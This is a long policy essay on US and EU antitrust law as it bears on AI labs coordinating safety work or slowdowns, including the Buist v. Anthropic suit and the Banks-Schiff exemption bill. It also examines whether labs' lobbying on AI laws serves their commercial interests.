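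The carmakers settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. They promised not to agree on delays and to let others use their patents free of charge. Because they settled, no court decided whether an agreement to develop something slowly is illegal in itself.

The European Commission did reach a decision in a similar case. From 2009 to 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but they assured each other that none would compete by doing so. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

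The Commission had never before found a cartel that restricted only technical development, with no agreement on prices, so it reduced the fines by 20%. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were lawful, including a standard filler neck for the fluid and joint work on dosing software.

Supporters of pacing can point out that the labs would be delaying something dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back a safety feature. This moral difference might persuade a judge not to condemn the agreement outright. But a slowdown would delay useful abilities along with dangerous ones. For example, a model that can break into computers may also be the best at protecting them.

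The car cases apply more directly to an agreement about safeguards. Suppose the labs adopt a common filter against requests for biological weapons, then agree that none of them will advertise a better one because that would start an expensive contest. Customers would lose the extra protection, and the agreement would be much like the one about AdBlue tanks. A common safety standard is easier to defend if it sets a minimum and lets any lab exceed it.

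### The shelters that already exist

US law protects some kinds of cooperation, though none of these protections fits an agreed slowdown well.

**Joint research.** Under a 1984 law, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss, not three times as much. Three labs could rely on this law to build a shared test for dangerous hacking skills. They generally couldn't rely on it to limit each other's separate research, because it excludes most such restrictions. Just Security's article adds that the notice procedure seldom suits urgent safety work, because a formal contract is often impractical.

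Congress gave standards organisations similar protection in 2004, provided their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. The labs' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have a legal as well as a moral reason to give outsiders votes and a right of appeal. But the law protects only the organisation, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for what they did inside it.

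Competitors may lobby together for a law that would hurt their rivals, even if that is their only aim. The Supreme Court established this in a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned against truckers. So the labs may jointly ask Congress for a compulsory slowdown, but they may not enforce one themselves in the meantime. In 1990 the Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though the lawyers were trying to influence the government.

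**Cyber-threat sharing.** In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about hacking threats. Many companies were still nervous, so the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 wrote that protection into law. The act covers information about ordinary computer security but not, for example, information about a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A bill drafted in June 2026 would extend the act through fiscal 2035, ArcaMax reports, but political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal.

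Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for a review letter saying whether it would object to a plan. The answers often take months, longer than the gap between some frontier model releases. The agencies can work faster, and in March 2020 they promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days. Even a favourable letter only describes what the agency intends to do, and customers can still sue.

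General guidance would help companies that do not want to ask for a letter, but the two agencies withdrew the main document, their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, in late 2024 after 24 years. They later asked the public for ideas about a replacement. They were still working on it in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Informal encouragement from the White House does not protect companies from competition law either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise its price, and it refused to accept as an excuse that officials might have known and approved. The same problem arises when the labs say that the administration told them to agree on standards within the industry.

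### Does the law really stop useful cooperation?

Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told legislators that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. He said that because of antitrust concerns, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers when safety cooperation does not happen.

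These accounts are plausible, since a lawyer risks much less by blocking a harmless conversation than by allowing an illegal one. But the people giving them want the law to change. Members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the senators' offices on the Banks-Schiff bill, wrote the Just Security article. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the labs apart. Distillation is also a poor test of whether the law obstructs safety, because stopping it would protect the labs' sales as well as the public.

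Evan Miller of the law firm V&E is less worried, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. Six competitors have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without a new law, which supports his view, but we can't tell from this how many useful exchanges their lawyers prevented.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

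Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (named as SpaceXAI in the complaint). They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on behalf of all paying subscribers nationwide. Their only claim, under section 1, is that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

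Cartel cases usually depend on secret emails or a member who confesses. These plaintiffs have neither, so they rely on public statements and press reports. They allege that Amodei's essay was the offer and that the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis were the acceptance. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, as Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, and after the engineers' case they do not need to.

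The plaintiffs also use the debate about an exemption as evidence. Amodei had written that the government might need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The plaintiffs treat the request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the reply as proof that they went ahead anyway. Asking whether a plan is legal may therefore count against a careful company later. But a court could just as easily conclude from the request that Anthropic wanted permission before it agreed to anything.

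#### Was there an agreement?

An agreement can be illegal even if the companies make it in public. In a 1939 case, the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, addressed to all of them by name, asking them to restrict cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement, partly because each distributor would have lost business by acting alone. The labs say that slowing down alone would put them at a disadvantage, so if all four slowed down, the plaintiffs could use the same reasoning to argue that they had agreed to do so.

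But so far nobody has shown that they did. Altman was the only one to promise anything in reply to the essay, and he promised only to admit outside evaluators. His later remark that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" may help the plaintiffs most, but it is not a promise. The labs' autumn releases showed no sign of a slowdown.

Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs must describe facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand a company's internal documents, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The subscribers' best chance may be the private meetings. According to the complaint, representatives of the companies have met regularly since July, and OpenAI has confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic. The meetings probably do not help the subscribers if they covered only jailbreaks and testing, but the case becomes much stronger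 if the labs discussed when to train or release their next models.

A company can face legal action for inviting rivals to collude even if none of them accepts. The FTC has a separate power to stop unfair methods of competition, and it has used that power against such invitations. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, which prints newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a public call with investors to describe a way to end a price war. The comparison with Amodei's essay is imperfect, because the essay gave safety reasons and asked for government help. A promise to slow down "if others do" is closer to an illegal invitation than a promise to slow down regardless.

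#### Was anybody harmed?

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for a steady supply of better models, so a slower supply at the same price is a "quality-adjusted overcharge". This is reasonable, since a cereal company that puts less in each box without lowering the price has in effect raised it. But the overcharge is difficult to measure, because a court would have to estimate how good a model would have been if the labs had raced harder.

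Suppose an agreement to delay a release makes each subscription worth $2 a month less than it would have been, and 10 million people subscribe for six months. They would lose $120 million, and triple damages would be $360 million. If the true difference is 20 cents a month, triple damages would be $36 million. If the delay also prevented faults that would have annoyed customers, the loss might be zero.

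The plaintiffs concede that the agreement had not yet affected the products on sale in September, since models take months to develop, but they argue that it had already changed each company's incentives. This argument may help their request for a court order, which requires only a threatened loss, more than their request for money.

As of 3 October, none of the companies had answered the complaint, and the judge had not certified a class. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

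A victory for the companies might not settle whether labs can legally agree to slow down. If the judge finds that there was no agreement, the court won't need to decide that question, and the labs will learn only that they can publicly praise someone else's essay without breaking competition law.

### What the Banks-Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would protect the exchange of data and also let competitors agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI. However, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage.

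The bill covers six risks:

- Theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, if it seriously threatens national security.
- Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.
- Serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
- AI that improves itself, or greatly helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates one of the risks above.
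- Weak security that creates one of these risks or benefits a hostile country.

The fifth item covers Amodei's main reason for slowing down. The labs could therefore use the bill for a broad pacing agreement as well as a short delay over one fault, provided they could connect the agreement to a specific danger.

Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they wanted to reduce and what they planned to restrict, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill defines this to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served another purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an illegal agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase the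 covered risks overall.

Placing the burden of proof on the companies is a serious safeguard, but it is hard to apply when a lab has mixed motives. Labs may find the protection too uncertain to use if courts read "exclusive purpose" strictly, while a looser reading could protect a commercially convenient delay because it also had a safety purpose.

The test also leaves out the size of the restriction. Suppose three labs discover their agents can switch off hospital alarms. They notify the Justice Department and the next day begin a six-month delay of all their new models, although two weeks would have been enough to fix the fault. A court might treat the extra months as evidence of another motive. But if it believed the labs were sincerely being cautious, customers would have no claim. Under the rule of reason, by contrast, a plaintiff could win by showing that a less restrictive agreement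 would have worked.

Outsiders have further reasons to worry about the drafting. The senators' summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as still illegal. But the sentence in the bill that rules these out applies only to the clause on sharing information and assistance, not to the clause on delays and limits.

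That second clause also covers other companies' models. Large cloud providers could notify the government that they had agreed to "limit the use" of a competitor's open-weight model by refusing to host it. They would still have to prove that safety was the agreement's only purpose, which would be hard for a company that sells a rival model. But the competitor might be out of business before a court decided, and it might not know about the agreement, because the bill keeps the notices secret from the public.

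Congress could fix much of this without weakening the protection for safety. It could apply the ban on boycotts to both clauses, limit joint delays to the participants' own models, and make each delay expire after a few months unless the companies gave fresh evidence. It could also publish a short version of each notice without the dangerous details. These changes would hardly hinder a lab that only wanted to repair a fault.

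Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the same proposal in the House. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted either measure when the subscribers sued in September.

### An exemption, guidance or neither

Amodei and Altman may have been discussing different things when they seemed to disagree about whether the labs need permission. Altman wrote that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). He is probably right that labs can admit evaluators and share test results without waiting. But Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress, and the labs could hardly agree on those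 without a change in the law.

Politicians from both parties support the bill, but an exemption has powerful opponents. Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would give one to "the most powerful companies in the history of the world". The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes it as a request for a broad exemption, which is not what Amodei asked for in his essay.

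Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests are compatible, since a lab that thinks the danger is urgent might want an exemption until a regulator exists. But a lab that wants less competition might also ask for both.

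*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". It proposes a way to organise safety talks without one until Washington has better leadership. The history of standards bodies supports this suspicion, since Hydrolevel's competitor also had a safety argument. An exemption would remove the threat of a lawsuit just when the labs were most tempted to discuss more than safety.

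The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One respondent thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for review letters. Another worried that Congress would pass rules that technology would soon make obsolete.

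The Chamber's survey is more useful for the experts' reasoning than as a measure of expert opinion, because the Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, published their answers anonymously and did not say how many replied. The experts also disagreed about the law. One warned that the engineers' case may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. If that is right, agency guidance can't make an agreed slowdown legal, because an agency can't overrule the Supreme Court.

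Guidance would therefore help most with the milder forms of cooperation. The agencies could say they will not object if labs exchange jailbreaks, build shared tests or report incidents, as long as nobody discusses prices or launch plans. That would do very little harm to competition and might persuade a cautious lawyer to approve a useful call. But it would not stop customers from suing, as the four subscribers did.

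Labs that want to delay together need either an exemption or a law that imposes the delay on all of them. A law would remove the need for an agreement and let elected politicians decide how long customers should wait. One expert in the Chamber's canvass preferred this kind of advance regulation, and the Supreme Court suggested the same to the engineers. Passing a law takes longer than reaching an agreement among a few labs, so there is still a case for a narrow exemption in an emergency. The case is weaker for an open-ended slowdown, which gives Congress time to act.

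### Europe and Britain

An American exemption would not protect a lab in Europe. EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Unlike the Sherman Act, it contains a written exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and do not eliminate competition. British law has almost the same test.

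That wording leaves somewhat more room for safety arguments than the engineers' case does. If a delay prevented an attack on the power grid, the labs' customers would benefit along with everyone else, so the labs could argue that consumers had received their share. They would still have to show that the delay was necessary and would work. If every leading lab took part, they would also find it hard to show that some competition remained.

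In a 2021 article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined proposals for cooperation between AI developers under EU law. They found that some could conflict with competition law, but argued that careful design could reduce the conflict. One proposal was a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with a careful rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. This might prevent a dangerous final race, but it would also remove one of the few companies able to compete with that rival.

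Regulators could adapt two European policies on environmental cooperation to cover shared tests and minimum safeguards for AI. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines protect some joint environmental standards if the process is open, nobody has to join, outsiders can use the standard and every company remains free to do better. Britain's competition authority offers informal advice on environmental agreements and will generally not fine companies that discussed their plans with it in good faith.

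Competition regulators may be reluctant to approve a slowdown. The EU's competition chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. The labs could start by showing EU and US regulators a written plan that names the danger, the models covered and the plan's end date.

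## Do the labs' positions on AI laws match their commercial interests?

The labs' positions usually fit their commercial interests, though seldom in the way their critics describe. Most of the laws they have supported exempt small firms, which weakens the usual accusation that they want strict rules to crush small competitors. Several labs have worked harder to keep rules weak than to make them strict. Anthropic is a partial exception because it has backed rules that would bind it, but in October 2026 it was circulating a draft bill that would have made dangerous models, including its own, hard to block.

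### What each explanation predicts

A lab that uses safety as a cover for regulatory capture would likely support rules that burden smaller rivals more than itself and oppose rules that restrict it. A lab that is sincere about safety would likely accept even the rules that burden it most.

Real laws seldom offer such a clean test. A sincere lab might oppose a strict law because it is badly written, and a cynical one might praise a strict bill because it expects a veto. A lab's support for a law that requires what it already does is weak evidence of its motives. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared laws and bills up to June 2026, the strictest state bills failed and more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Most state laws that passed are therefore poor tests of a lab's motives.

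A company can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. It might call for "sensible rules", persuade lawmakers to remove the clauses that could stop a launch, and then get Congress to bar states from going further. This wouldn't hurt small competitors and might help some, but the public would lose protection. Critics who look only for rules that exclude start-ups would miss this kind of capture.

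### OpenAI's licence and Europe's rules

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could take a licence away. He also wanted the rules to spare small companies and open-source projects. OpenAI had the leading model at the time, so the licensing rules would have applied to it first. But established companies often favour licensing because newcomers need licences too.

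OpenAI was less welcoming of specific draft legislation. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials the previous year, arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a "high-risk" system. The European Parliament's version of the AI Act later left out a proposal to treat all general-purpose models as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied on the same question, so the omission can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. A week after his Senate appearance, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

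By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind about licences. When a senator asked about requiring government approval before a release, he called the idea "disastrous". Chinese labs had caught up a good deal in the previous two years, which might have been a sincere reason for the change. But his new view also suited his company, which had a launch every few months.

The final AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is a tenth of California's (DLA Piper, 2025), and the Act does not exempt companies with low revenue. If large labs mainly wanted to burden smaller rivals, they should have liked the Act, because France's Mistral has to meet much the same duties as Google with far less money.

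The labs mostly complained about the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they are following the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere signed, but Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Mistral signed even though it had joined other European companies that month in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

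Signing was an easy way to reduce legal risk, because the Act binds these companies whether or not they sign. Meta's refusal is more informative about commercial motives, because the company had built its reputation in AI on open-weight models, whose developers have the most to lose from duties that continue after release.

### California and New York

American states wrote their thresholds to spare small firms, and they raised them as the bills moved forward.

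| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Financial threshold for the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ | Over $100 million to train the model | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed (2025) | 10²⁶ | At least $100 million in computing costs | Amended |
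| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, strictest general-purpose duties | 10²⁵ | None | In force since August 2025 |
| Anthropic's federal framework (June 2026) | 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Proposal |

SB 1047 was the hardest test for the labs because it would have required more than they were already doing. The bill would have made developers guard against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, hire outside auditors every year, and keep the ability to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI wanted Congress, rather than a state, to set such rules.

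Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Anthropic had helped weaken the bill and then gave it lukewarm support. It still supported the bill more than its main competitors did, even though the law would have covered its own next large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because its thresholds would have missed smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

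Its successor, SB 53, mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An early version had no revenue threshold, so a California State Assembly committee added one of $100 million to avoid burdening start-ups. Business groups still opposed the bill. According to a later Assembly analysis, lawmakers responded by raising the threshold to $500 million and dropping independent audits that would have been required from 2030.

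Raising the threshold helped firms with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. Dropping the audits helped Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because the higher threshold exempted the smaller firms anyway. Trade groups speaking for "the industry" can win both kinds of concession at once, and helping start-ups makes for better publicity.

Anthropic endorsed the narrowed bill in September 2025. It already published its own framework, so the law required little more of it. OpenAI had suggested that California accept compliance with the EU code, or a testing agreement with the US government, as a substitute. It had already agreed to both, so this would have required almost nothing new of it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

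Any fixed cost of complying with SB 53 is a greater burden for Anthropic than for Google, whose parent company had about $350 billion in revenue in 2024. If labs supported rules to raise rivals' costs, Google should have supported SB 53 more strongly than Anthropic did, but it never endorsed the law.

When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it too broad and warned that its fines could hurt smaller companies. One of its sponsors replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Since the main duties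 now fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, nearly all the benefit of the lower fines goes to large developers.

New York kept one stricter rule, which requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)).

### Five companies side by side

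The labs differ most over whether a federal law should override state laws, which lawyers call preemption, and over who may stop a release.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU code | Federal law overriding state AI laws | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lukewarm support after changes | Endorsed | Signed | Only if the federal law is rigorous | Yes, but its October draft required a court order |
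| OpenAI | Opposed | Proposed substitutes | Signed | In favour | Compulsory tests, but the tester cannot block |
| Google | Opposed | No endorsement | Signed, with reservations | In favour | Demis Hassabis proposed a compulsory pass before US release |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once signed | Refused | In favour | Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed a supervised testing body |
| Nvidia | No prominent position | No prominent position | Not among the first signatories | In favour | Jensen Huang reportedly opposed the same body |

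Commercial interest explains Meta's and Nvidia's positions well. Nvidia sells the chips that train AI models, so it loses sales if a rule slows training. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that separate state laws would bring the industry to a halt, and he has campaigned against limits on chip exports.

OpenAI's record fits the theory that companies keep rules weak. Its June 2026 federal proposal would require a government test before each release, but the testers could not block the release, and a developer could launch if the testers missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that such a rule would constrain developers only to the extent that the testing agency had enough staff to keep up.

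It is harder to tell whether Google's positions match its commercial interests. Google opposed SB 1047, but Hassabis's plan for compulsory tests before a US release would bind Google as tightly as any other lab. The plan would also let Google help design the tests, and Google has so far given up nothing by proposing it.

Anthropic fits the capture theory least well. In 2025 it broke with the rest of the industry by opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then rejected 99 to 1. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company again told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law.

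### What Anthropic asked of Congress

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure alone was no longer enough. He compared AI models to aircraft and called for mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favouritism.

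The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover only companies that pass both a compute threshold and a financial one, and its fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. It now proposed $500 million, which would exempt more small firms, whereas a lab hoping to crush start-ups would have lowered the threshold.

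#### The leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess frontier models. But Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected the evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

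Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would have decided every question afresh. The draft required the court to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

A model also had to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries before the government could act (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)).

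Anthropic's draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, two of which Anthropic had praised the year before. The FRONTIER Act would override them too, but would replace them with stronger federal rules. Anthropic's draft would have prevented state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

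Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put the June framework into legal language because congressional offices had asked for it, and that it did not contain everything the company wanted. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that such a draft serves as a template or anchor, so a company that circulates a weak one has told Congress what it would settle for.

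The draft is the best evidence against Anthropic, because the company did not expect the public to read it. But it doesn't support the usual accusation that labs want rules that hurt smaller competitors. Self-certified evaluators are cheap for small firms, and a court that doesn't have to defer to the government protects Cohere as well as Anthropic. The Trump administration had already acted against Anthropic, and Hashim and Mowshowitz both think the company feared arbitrary use of government power. That fear is reasonable and could justify a right of appeal to a court, but it does not justify letting evaluators certify themselves.

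Hashim thinks the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules for securing AI companies, for models that escape containment, and for automated research.

#### The five principles of November

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Each would affect Anthropic's business differently.

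| Principle | What it could cost Anthropic | How it could help Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a lab starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Secrecy about unreleased models | It already publishes risk reports |
| Compulsory tests by the government or licensed evaluators, with power to block releases and internal training | A great deal, if its model is the first to fail | Its older, approved models keep selling while a newcomer waits |
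| Embedded evaluators in every frontier company | Little, because it already has them | Rivals would bear a cost that it already bears |
| A speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement | Most of all if it has the best model | Little |
| A limit on how fast the whole industry's models improve | Sales of better models | A leader might keep its lead for longer |

The second principle reverses much of the October draft. Evaluators would need a licence, and the government could stop a lab from training a model as well as from releasing it publicly. Amodei still wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

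The fourth principle is hard to explain as regulatory capture. It could stop a lab from using a much better model to build the next one, and the leading lab has the most to lose from that. The third and fifth principles fit Anthropic's interests well. So do the measures against China that Amodei wants alongside the five principles, such as tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation. These measures would restrict Anthropic's foreign competitors and place almost no burden on Anthropic.

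Amodei may never have to follow these rules. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A company risks little by supporting a demanding law that is unlikely to pass. If the bill Anthropic sends to Congress in 2027 includes licensed evaluators and the power to block internal training, it will be better evidence of sincerity than the essay.

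### The case for capture

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

The argument that Anthropic's positions serve its commercial interests can be made even if everyone there is honest. The company sells closed models and promotes them as the careful choice, so each warning about AI also advertises its product. The rules it proposes closely resemble its own practices, including published frameworks and embedded evaluators, so competitors would have to build what it already has. Complying with each new state law takes more lawyers, which Anthropic can afford. Its staff also draft bills that few members of Congress have the expertise to rewrite.

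Sacks renewed the attack when the October draft leaked. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported his argument that the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His concern about the threshold is reasonable, because many start-ups can raise enough money to reach it. If a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a model that needs 10²⁵ calculations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million. A model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ costs about $140 million. Under the June framework, start-ups that crossed the lower threshold would still be exempt until they earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research, so his warning depends on Congress or a regulator weakening those financial limits.

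Advocates of open-weight models fear that regulation will eliminate these models, not just add paperwork. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture AI regulation. In November 2025 he said that people were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence". SB 1047 gave this fear some support. It could have made a developer responsible for dangerous versions that other people made from its model, unless those people had spent at least $10 million changing it. Meta could not have monitored the people who modified its open models, whereas OpenAI could have closed its customers' accounts.

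Supporters of regulation also make a version of the accusation. Noah (2026) wrote in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, a New Republic article, that Trump was a fool to think AI needed no regulation, but that the country should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This criticism holds up better than Sacks's because a lab that writes its own rules has captured its regulator even if the rules are mild, so critics don't have to show that the labs want strict ones.

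### The replies, and the money behind both sides

In October 2025, Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them buy its models. Most AI start-ups are indeed customers of the labs, because they build products on other companies' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't cover such firms. Amodei's argument is weaker for the few small companies that train large models themselves, because they compete with Anthropic.

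Anthropic's opponents also have money at stake. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many AI companies that regulation could slow down. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI, and he denied any conflict of interest. A financial motive is no more reason to dismiss Anthropic's case for rules than its opponents' case against them, and readers would do better to judge each clause by what it does.

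Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules. Its backers include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

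Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports a higher total, over $180 million, which counts donations from AI companies and a few rich individuals to political groups, including groups that do not name their donors. Meta has also put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees for state elections.

Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that has funding for its research and staff can ask other donors for campaign money.

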